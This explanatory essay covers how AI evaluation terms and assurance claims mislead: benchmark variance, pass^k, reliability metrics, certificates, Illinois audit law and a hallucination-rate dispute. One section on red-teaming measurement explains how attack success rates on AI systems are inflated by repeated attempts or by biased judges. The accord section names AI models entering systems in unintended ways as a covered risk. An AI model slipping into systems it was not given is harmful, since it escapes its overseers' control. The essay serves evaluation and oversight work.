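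The same answer can also be marked right or wrong depending on how it is scored. *Rollout Cards* (2026) compares the code of several implementations of the same benchmarks. If a model writes 0.5 where the answer key has the fraction ½, one implementation may accept the answer while another rejects it.

Even with every setting fixed, one run may not be enough to decide whether a system passes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 tool-use tasks in an identical configuration, with scores ranging from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of the variation came from the system under test, and some from the language model that marked it, which wrote new marking criteria each time. With a pass mark of 70%, the same system would have passed on some runs and failed on others. Metrologists would expect a score like this to be reported with its uncertainty.

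### Eight runs of the same task

The referral model always puts the same letter in the same group, but many AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent averages a 90% success rate across many tasks, how often will it complete the same task eight times out of eight?

Two agents with the same average success rate of 90% can differ in how likely they are to succeed on all eight runs of a randomly chosen task. If every run of every task has an independent 90% chance of success, that likelihood is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. It is 90% for an agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

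In general, if pᵢ is the chance of success on task i and there are n tasks, then:

- average success per run = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- average chance of eight successes = (p₁⁸ + p₂⁸ + … + pₙ⁸) / n

For independent runs that average 90% success, the two cases above are the extremes. The eight-run figure can't exceed 90%, because raising a probability to the eighth power never increases it. It can't fall below 43% (0.9⁸), because the eighth power is a convex function, so its average across tasks is lowest when every task has the same chance of success.

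The 43% agent is more useful when someone can check the work and try again, because it will almost certainly succeed at any task within eight attempts. If nobody checks, the 90% agent is safer, and its owner can learn which tasks to give to a person instead.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of them does. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but succeeded on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%. The paper labels the 25% figure "pass@8", which is the name of the older measure and can never be lower than the single-attempt figure.

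*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. Two of the models had almost the same average.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks completed on all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks never completed | 147 | 31 |

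GPT-6 Astra is much more predictable, both when it fails and when it succeeds. A seller could truthfully call either model better by choosing which row to cite.

Even if evaluators agreed to report pass^k, they could still calculate it with different formulas. Kimi-K3 completed 68 of the 507 tasks (13.4%) on every attempt, but its published pass^20 is 17.6%. The researchers raised each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes out of 20 adds 0.36 to the total instead of 0. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but chose it because the formula in *τ-bench* gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

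The gap is larger when there are few trials. *AgentWorld* (2026) reports a pass^8 of 2.2% for an example agent that succeeds in 8 out of 10 trials, because only one of the 45 ways to pick eight of those trials contains nothing but successes. Raising the success rate to the eighth power gives about 17% from the same data. The paper interprets 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17%. The formula that gives 2.2% is correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but it can be far from the true value in any one of them.

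The name of the measure varies too. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate and calls the result "robustness". This test repeats the same task, whereas most engineers would expect a robustness test to change the inputs or conditions.

### Average and worst-case performance

Tests that do change the inputs can also score the results in several ways. Suppose a laboratory rewrites 1,000 letters in five ways without changing their meaning, and a model sorts 90% of the letters in each version correctly. Its average score and its worst score are both 90%. But the share of letters it sorts correctly in all five versions could be anywhere from 50%, if it fails on different letters each time, to 90%, if it fails on the same ones.

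A hospital trying to predict next month's errors needs the average. A patient wondering whether a doctor's choice of words could delay their treatment would care more about the share of letters that come out right in every version.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the size and source of such effects. It added typing errors, stray spaces, extra characters and paraphrases to well-known benchmarks, and reported how far accuracy fell from the clean version to the worst version in each group of changes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst changes to words or characters lowered accuracy by 6.5% on average across six multiple-choice benchmarks, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4%. For GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, the figures were 9.3% and 5.7%. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell by 21.6% when characters such as quotation marks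 surrounded the question.

A laboratory that tests only paraphrases could call Claude Opus 4.5 highly robust, while one that tests typing errors would find it less so. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

Romanou and colleagues also separated questions that a model consistently gets right or wrong from questions where the answer depends on the wording. Wording accounted for up to half of the variation in some models' results. This may be an overestimate, because they ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of wording from randomness.

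Other researchers have found larger swings. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a paper on medical models, cites earlier work on general-purpose language models in which performance varied by up to 45% between prompts with the same meaning.

### Dividing reliability into parts

Some researchers have responded to these problems by replacing the single word with several measurements. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other safety-critical industries, and divided the reliability of AI agents into four dimensions with twelve metrics between them:

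- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy it keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are.

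The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers also rephrased the instructions five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still had trouble with rephrased instructions.

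The airline tasks came from *τ-bench*, which originally had 50 of them. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues dropped those. When they put the faulty tasks back for comparison, many agents looked less reliable, especially in how well their confidence matched their results. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident.

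Their measure of outcome consistency differs from the engineering idea of reliability. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs of every task scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the others gets the maximum score of 1, and so does an agent that fails at everything. The researchers deliberately measure consistency separately from accuracy, but an engineer would not call the last agent reliable.

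The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent can therefore raise its score while becoming more dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately and advise treating it as a hard constraint, but a company could easily quote the overall score alone.

The researchers say their metrics are a temporary substitute for the engineering definition of reliability, not a redefinition of it. The engineering definition requires a settled idea of failure, a known mix of tasks and a limited set of operating conditions, and general-purpose agents have none of these yet. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) divides reliability into three dimensions instead of their four.

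### Comparing attack success rates

The same difficulties affect security testing, where testers try to make an AI system break its rules and report the share of their goals they achieve. People use these attack success rates to rank systems by safety. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such comparisons are meaningful only if the quantities behind the rates are comparable (which they call conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those quantities accurately.

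To explain conceptual coherence, they imagine a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. No competent researcher would accept that comparison, but they found an equivalent in a published comparison of two attack methods. One method was scored on a single attempt at each goal, and the other on the best of 392. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the second method had a large advantage regardless of which was better.

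An otherwise fair comparison can still mislead if the automated judge scoring the attacks makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, where half of the attacks on each succeed. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but its scores give a success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because it misses more real successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

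The test items may also be poor examples of the concept. Researchers examined the ten requests about political activities in one published set of "harmful" requests and found only one where complying would clearly violate the provider's policy. A system that answered the other nine might look unsafe just for being helpful.

### Whether better definitions would be enough

Better definitions would help with some of this. If the contract had defined a failure as an urgent letter placed in the routine group, laboratory B could not have counted other mistakes as failures. Desai and colleagues point out that without a precise definition of the concept being tested, it is hard to tell whether two tests disagree because one is faulty or because they measure different things. The first of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations is to define the phenomenon.

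But definitions alone would not make results comparable. The 23 runs that ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% had the same tasks and configuration. The three evaluation packages nominally ran the same benchmark, and the competing formulas for pass^k all start from the same definition.

More detailed definitions would make results far more comparable. The contract could define "reliable" as an average score of at least 95% over 20 runs on a named set of letters, using a specified version of the scoring software. But that would mean standardizing the whole test, which is a much bigger job than agreeing on a glossary entry, and it would not ensure that the test was good. If the agreed scoring rule had a flaw, every laboratory would repeat it. Developers also tend to tune their systems to a popular test, so a fixed set of letters would probably become less informative each year.

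Better records are a more modest remedy. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results, down to individual answers, and uses it to compare published scores with local reruns. In one case, the published answers were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. A definition of the property would not have uncovered that. Even with the format, researchers can't always explain a mismatch when nobody recorded how the model was run.

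The two laboratories could exchange test letters, and each could run the other's set under its own scoring rule. This would show the hospital how much of the gap between 99.9% and 71% comes from the choice of letters.

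## What AI certificates and audits cover

The hospital could stop comparing laboratories and ask the company for a certificate. Several organizations offer AI certificates, but a certificate may cover a company's procedures, a single piece of software, or a person who has passed an exam.

The most general AI certification is to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to develop or run AI. The testing company TÜV Austria certifies individual AI systems under an Austrian scheme called Trusted AI. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* describes a program based on ethical criteria. HITRUST, a US organization best known for certifying the security of health data, launched an AI security certification in 2024. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, written by a start-up that also insures them.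 Singapore's AI Verify is a government-backed testing kit that produces a report instead of a certificate.

| Scheme | Object | Properties named | Source of definitions | Evidence | Assessor and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization's AI management system | The organization sets its own objectives | The standard itself and ISO/IEC 22989 | Policies, records and interviews | A certification body; three years, with yearly checks |
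| Trusted AI | An AI system in a defined use | Robustness, reliability, secure development, data protection, responsible use | TÜV Austria and its research partners | Performance measures and technical inspections | TÜV Austria |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A product or, under a separate certificate, a professional | Transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias, privacy | IEEE's own ethical criteria | Assessment against those criteria | Assessors authorized by IEEE |
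| HITRUST | Security controls around an AI system in use | Security | HITRUST's control framework | Tests of the controls | An outside assessor, then HITRUST; one or two years |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | Data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, effects on society | The start-up's own standard | Review of controls and technical tests | An approved auditor; one year, with new tests every quarter |
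| AI Verify | None; the output is a test report | Eleven principles, including safety and robustness | Singapore's testing framework | Software tests and process checklists | The company itself or a tester it chooses; no certificate to expire |

The name of a scheme can suggest broader coverage than its criteria provide. IEEE calls its program "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI", but none of its four criteria is reliability, robustness or safety, although NIST puts reliability and safety near the top of its list for trustworthy AI. In principle, the referral model could earn the mark while putting heart patients last in the queue, as long as it was open about how it worked, kept patients' letters private and performed equally badly for every group of patients.

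A HITRUST certificate would reassure the hospital about the system's protection against attackers, but would not show that the model correctly interprets "tightness in the chest". Singapore's government warns that a system tested with AI Verify may still have risks and biases.

### A certified company and an untested model

Suppose the referral company applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An auditor reads the company's AI policy, interviews staff, and samples records to check whether people follow its procedures. One procedure requires the team to test every new version on misspelled letters and have a manager approve the results. The auditor confirms that the team ran the tests and a manager approved the results.

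The auditor does not rerun the tests, and the company chose the 2% limit itself. If the company had chosen 10%, the auditor would probably have asked why, but a company that gave a plausible answer could hold the same certificate with a much worse model.

The brochure then describes the product as "ISO-certified AI". ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and the certificate covers the company's management system. The hospital manager will probably assume that an expert has examined the model and found it safe. Companies and their products often share a name, which makes the mistake easier to make.

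*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) cites a distinction between process audits, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the AI system's properties and capabilities. A buyer who sees only the word "certified" cannot tell which kind of audit took place.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars companies from putting a management-system mark on a product, its packaging or a laboratory's test report, or using it in any way that people might take to mean the product itself conforms. A company may state on the packaging that it has a certified management system, but the statement must name the company, the standard and the certifier, and must not imply that the product is certified. Certifiers must act against misleading uses, and can suspend or withdraw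 a certificate.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 17030, covers third-party marks more generally, including marks for products. Under this standard, the owner of a mark is expected to control how companies use it and to make information about its meaning available.

The referral company's brochure would break these rules, but they are harder to apply to a chatbot than to a packaged product. A chatbot has no packaging, and its maker's home page may advertise the company, give users access to the product, or both. Placing a management-system logo beside the "Start chatting" button seems to violate the spirit of the rules, but a certifier would have to notice it and object to the conduct of a paying client.

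### An announcement from Austria

Schemes that examine the AI system itself avoid the main confusion, but buyers still need to read their announcements carefully. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) is a press release from TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV Austria, a software research centre and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. Its translated headline is that companies can already rely on independent certification for trustworthy AI.

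In the text, managing director Michael Weberberger says companies can have an AI system examined and certified for trustworthiness, *Sicherheit* and suitability for its particular use. The limit to a particular use makes this claim much narrower than the headline. TRUSTIFAI deserves some credit for including that limit in its sales pitch, since many sellers would have left it out.

*Sicherheit* is harder to interpret because, like *anquan* in Chinese, it can mean either safety or security. The closest item in the release's description of what the assessors examine is secure software development, but someone who understood *Sicherheit* as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm would expect an analysis of how the system could hurt people. The release also lists robustness and reliability without defining either, so a buyer would have to ask which of the competing definitions the assessors use.

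It is also unclear how "independent" the certification is. TRUSTIFAI offers to help clients build their AI governance and prepare for certification, and TÜV Austria, which part-owns TRUSTIFAI, then issues the certificate. TÜV Austria is independent of the client in that it did not make the client's product. But standards for certifiers treat advice to clients as a threat to impartiality, and the release does not explain how the partners separate advising from certifying. They may have a good arrangement, but a buyer should ask to see it.

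### The case for certifying processes

Management-system certificates still have some value, and model tests have serious weaknesses too, as the two laboratories' results of 99.9% and 71% showed. A test result also goes out of date when the company retrains its model, while a well-kept habit of testing before release carries over to the next version.

Some dangers are also easier to find by examining an organization. An auditor who asks for the referral company's hazard analysis and learns that nobody wrote one has reason to worry, whatever the model's test scores. According to earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues, AI audits rarely hold anyone accountable, partly because auditors focus on model outputs, which keeps them from understanding the organization around the model.

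The weak point in the case is the link between good processes and safe products. Kim and colleagues rely on the premise, which they call widely accepted, that design and governance shape how a system behaves. They say that proving it would take long studies across several fields. In their own method, assessors interview everyone from the organization's leaders to the people the system affects, study the system's data, models and test results, and grade both the process and the outcomes against a table of good practice.

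Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. The researchers found it usable and good at uncovering problems specific to each system, but they ran both trials themselves, and neither trial could show whether organizations that score well later cause less harm.

The premise is still plausible, because a company that records and investigates its failures will probably have fewer of them than one that doesn't. But the company can follow a bad plan faithfully, and it can apply for a certificate that covers only one office or product line. A process certificate supports a modest claim, such as "an outside auditor found that this company follows its own testing procedure". The hospital should want both the certificate and a test on its own letters.

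### What counts as an independent audit

The word "audit" already had two meanings in this field, which differ on whether a company's review of itself counts. Kim and colleagues add a third, in which an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, to find what is wrong. In their usage, assurance also examines the process, continues throughout the system's life and helps its makers improve it. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit falls mostly outside their definition of an audit.

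The meanings of "independent" and "third-party" also vary. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a third party is independent of the organization that provides the product. Kim and colleagues define third-party assessors as people outside the *team* that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, their definition would let a company's compliance department act as a third party to its engineers, although the paper's stated aim of avoiding conflicts of interest suggests that they meant people outside the company.

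These differences matter more now that governments are using the words. Illinois requires outside audits of the largest AI developers, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

### Illinois and the White House accord

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

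President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement, on September 29, 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the company's board. In early December, the companies set dates for these layers.

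| | Illinois act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Voluntary |
| Who must comply | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the act, and the controls that support it | Whether the company's controls work |
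| Risks covered | Catastrophic risks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems in unintended ways |
| Auditor's access | The act sets requirements | No reported terms |
| Auditor's conclusion | Whether the developer "substantially complied", with an explanation of each deviation | No reported form |
| Who sees the report | State officials; the public gets a redacted copy and a summary | The board committee |
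| Timing | Every year from 2028 | Hire by December 31, 2026, with no date to finish |

The Illinois act is much more precise, but its auditors will measure each developer partly against a plan the developer wrote. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* calls this plan a frontier AI framework and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The developer sets the thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous, and an auditor can confirm that the developer respected those thresholds even if another expert would have set them lower.

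The act also covers only a narrow part of safety. According to Levi and colleagues, a risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. A chatbot that gave 10,000 people bad medical advice and harmed them one at a time would probably fall outside the definition. A clean audit report would therefore support the claim "this developer substantially complied with Illinois's law on catastrophic risk", but not "this model is safe". In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley expects outside audits to increase customers' confidence in model safety and security. That confidence would be justified only for the risks the auditor looked at.

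Officials already describe the auditor's job differently from the accord itself. Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring suggests watching the models continuously, but an auditor could satisfy the accord by examining the controls once.

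Oddly, the deadline for hiring auditors also comes before the deadline for the standards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies must hire auditors by December 31 but have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. An auditor hired on time may have nothing to audit against for a month. The gap could be useful if the auditor comments on the standards before the company adopts them, but an auditor who helps write the standards will be less independent when judging them later.

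"Independent" has two meanings even within the accord. The outside auditor works for another organization, while the independent committee consists of the company's own directors. Boards commonly call directors independent if they have no management job or close business ties with the company. Such directors can be valuable critics, but in the vocabulary of conformity assessment they are still part of the first party.

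The Illinois auditor must be free of specified conflicts of interest, as Cooley notes, but the developer still hires the auditor. Accounts also differ on who is qualified. Levi and colleagues say auditors need technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* describes a looser requirement, under which competence includes experience with people who have that expertise. An accounting firm that hires a few machine-learning specialists could more easily meet the looser requirement.

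Auditors' access is the other practical difficulty. An auditor who sees only policy documents can establish that a company has a rule against releasing models that fail a bioweapons test. Checking whether the company followed the rule requires test logs, and judging whether the test was any good may require access to the model. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists access among the subjects on which the act sets requirements, whereas the accord, as publicly described, leaves each company and its auditor to decide how much access to allow.

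### How sure the auditor has to be

International standards for financial auditors recognize two levels of assurance, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the company complied with the criteria in all material respects". This provides a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Limited assurance takes less work, often mainly questions and comparisons, and the conclusion is worded negatively, such as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company did not comply".

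To most people these two sentences sound much alike, but a simple example shows how different the work behind them can be. Suppose a developer carried out 100 risk assessments last year and skipped the required review for five of them. An auditor who checks ten at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five. An auditor who checks 45 has about a 95% chance. If neither finds anything, both can truthfully report that they found no missing reviews, though the second report is far better evidence. (Real auditors choose their samples according to risk, and the two levels have no fixed sample sizes.)

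In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the accountancy body's head of tech policy, says the existing standard ISAE 3000 can be applied to AI, but that people still need to debate whether it is sufficient. ISAE 3000 covers assurance on subjects other than past financial statements and allows both reasonable and limited assurance. It sets out how to plan the work and word the conclusion, but someone else has to supply the criteria, and for AI safety these are often missing or vague.

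In the Illinois act, "substantially complied" concerns how much deviation an auditor can overlook. It does not set a level of assurance, since an auditor could be nearly certain or only fairly confident that a developer substantially complied. The act also tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors would probably take that to mean reasonable assurance, but an AI evaluation firm with no accounting background may not know that there are different levels to choose from. Regulators could remove the doubt by requiring each report to state its level of assurance.

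The accord's reported terms contain no equivalent wording. If one company's auditor provides reasonable assurance and another's provides limited assurance, both companies will be able to announce that an independent auditor reviewed their safety controls.

### Who checks the assessors

Buyers who can't judge an AI model usually can't judge an AI auditor either. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government called the quality of assurance services in the UK "unclear". It found that existing certifications of competence in AI assurance were hard to evaluate and that none came from an accredited organization. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

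The roadmap compares three ways to improve AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, as some other professions do; certifying the methods that assurance firms use, such as a procedure for testing a model for bias; and accrediting the firms themselves. The government excluded certification of AI products from the scope of the work.

The roadmap calls the second option "process certification", which is confusing because it means certifying an assessor's process for examining AI, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a developer's process for making it. A developer and its auditor could each have a "certified process" in these different senses without anyone having tested the model with a certified method.

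The UK government thought it was too early to certify assurance methods, although certification would make assessments more consistent and give buyers a better idea of what they were paying for. Certification can be slow and expensive. The roadmap gives the example of the Common Criteria, a security scheme in which approval takes six months to a year on average. Assurance firms also often combine several methods to suit a client, so one certified method may be a small part of the job. The most serious objection is that a certificate could lead people to believe that experts agree on a method when they don't, and then discourage firms from changing it as they learn more.

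Accreditation has a similar problem, because accreditors need standards to check firms against, and few exist. One exception is ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify firms to it. This would give buyers more reason to trust the certifier, but the certificate would still cover only the management system.

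The government therefore chose to start with practitioners. In June 2026 it backed the launch of an AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks: a voluntary code of ethics for practitioners, a framework of the skills that different assurance roles require, and a map of the information assurers need from their clients. A professional certification scheme may follow, probably beginning with AI auditing.

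The third task could be the most useful in the short run. Assurance firms told the government that clients often withhold information, either for commercial reasons or because they fear a security leak. The roadmap describes levels of access that range from documents alone to the inner workings of a model. If the consortium turned these into a short list of named levels, an auditor could state the level on the front page of a report, and a buyer would know whether the auditor had examined the model or only documents about it.

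The plan has weaknesses. Voluntary codes mostly attract firms that already behave well, and the developers who buy assurance will influence the rules through an industry group led by techUK, a trade association. A skills framework will also have to define what an AI auditor does. If it defines the job as checking procedures, a certified auditor may be qualified to inspect the referral company's paperwork without knowing how to test its model.

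## How loose terms mislead buyers and regulators

Many people who buy AI for their organizations say the vocabulary of assurance confuses them. Houghton and King (2024) studied the problem for the UK government in *AI Assurance Taxonomies*. Their consultancy, DG Cities, surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries and interviewed 30 leaders who develop or use AI in recruitment, finance or self-driving vehicles.

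Only 44% of leaders whose organizations already used AI felt comfortable showing that they complied with UK regulations. When asked what made assurance terms hard to understand, 31% of respondents chose a lack of international standardization, 26% chose a lack of clear definitions in the UK, and 6% saw no barriers.

Half of the respondents said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" have different meanings. This figure is hard to interpret because the words do differ in the official vocabularies, and people who agree that they differ may disagree about how. One respondent described an audit as a test by a third party, whereas a company can do its own testing and assessment. Under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a company can also audit itself, so this respondent could read "passed an audit" in a brochure and wrongly assume that a third party did the audit.

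People also used the same words for different worries. Leaders in the self-driving industry mostly associated AI risk with physical safety, while those in finance and recruitment associated it with bias and unfairness. A seller who advertised "low-risk AI" to both groups would be promising them different things. Only 10% of respondents preferred the government's own term, "AI assurance", and someone at a bank called it "too woolly". A developer of self-driving vehicles asked "what are you assuring?" and thought the problem was more fundamental than the choice of words.

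The survey measured reported confusion, but Houghton and King did not test whether unclear terms caused harm, such as leading someone to misread a certificate or buy a worse product. Some respondents may also have blamed definitions for difficulties with other causes. The most common reason for discomfort about compliance, which 52% gave, was that people did not understand the UK's approach to regulation, and defining terms such as "robust" would not fix that. An experiment could measure harm more directly by showing buyers one certificate in several wordings and asking what they think it covers.

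### The "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes for hospital staff. Such software sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces false or misleading text. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company said its "severe hallucination rate" was below 1 per 100,000 and its "critical hallucination rate" was below 0.001%. The two figures are equal, so it is unclear whether "severe" and "critical" were two categories of error or one.

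At least four major Texas hospitals used the software from Pieces. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated the company and alleged that its hallucination rate figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of its products. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had represented the rate accurately. The two sides settled in September 2024 without a fine. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) describes it as the first settlement by a state attorney general over generative AI under a consumer protection act.

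Pieces then accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. The settlement did not establish whether the advertised rate was true, so the case is evidence only of what the regulator suspected.

Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises its accuracy with a metric, it has to disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces also has to warn customers about known risks, including injuries that could result from inaccurate outputs. Lawyers' accounts differ on how long this lasts. Kelley Drye says the settlement ends automatically after five years, while Law360 says the state can demand proof of compliance indefinitely.

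The duty to disclose a definition is useful because a rate of "1 per 100,000" is incomplete without a unit. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate meant errors per summary, fewer than 54 of those summaries would contain a severe hallucination. But if it meant errors per statement, and an average summary contained 20 statements, the same rate would allow up to 1,080 severe hallucinations, and a doctor reading one summary would face 20 times the risk.

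"Severe" is just as open to interpretation. One hospital might call any error severe if it could change a patient's treatment, while another might reserve the word for errors that could kill. A wrong dose of a mild painkiller would then be severe at the first hospital but not at the second. Pieces said it had been developing a system for classifying hallucinations by risk, and that the industry lacked one. If so, the company had little choice but to invent its own scale, and its customers could not compare the result with a competitor's.

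### How many summaries someone has to check

Even with a perfect definition, it takes a great deal of evidence to show that an error is this rare. Suppose a company checks n summaries and finds no severe hallucinations. If the true rate is p and the summaries are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this probability at 5% and solve for p:

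- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

This is the "rule of three": after n outputs with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

| Summaries checked, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 per 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 per 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 |

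To support a claim of less than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, a company needs to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. A company that checked 100,000 and found none might think it had proved the claim, but it would get that result about one time in twenty even if the true rate were 3 per 100,000. If it finds one severe hallucination, it needs roughly 474,000 summaries to support the claim.

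The company probably needs more than 300,000 clean summaries. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so 300,000 summaries of 10,000 patients provide less evidence than 300,000 summaries of different patients. Reviewers also miss some mistakes, and if they catch only 80% of severe hallucinations, the company needs 375,000 clean summaries.

Checking 300,000 summaries against patients' records at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. Software could do it faster, but the company would then have to find out how many severe hallucinations the software misses.

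A company might try to support the claim with a shortcut. If one summary in 1,000 contains a hallucination of any kind, the company only has to show that fewer than one hallucination in 100 is severe. By the rule of three, that takes 300 hallucinations with no severe ones. Finding that many would still require checking about 300,000 summaries. The company could find them sooner by feeding the model unusually difficult records, but then the results would not represent ordinary use.

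Pieces had written far more than 300,000 summaries, enough for a test of this size. A hospital that knew how many of them had been checked, and how, could have calculated the rate itself. The settlement requires the company to disclose its method if it advertises another rate, which could give future customers that information.

### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

Regulators can disagree with companies, and with each other, about what a word means. On July 1, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to the FTC's announcement, President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

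Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems are designed to give accurate, objective and useful answers within the limits of the technology, and customers reasonably believe them. A company that secretly designs its system to pursue another objective, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving its customers. It can avoid the problem with a prominent disclosure, but not with a line in its terms of service.

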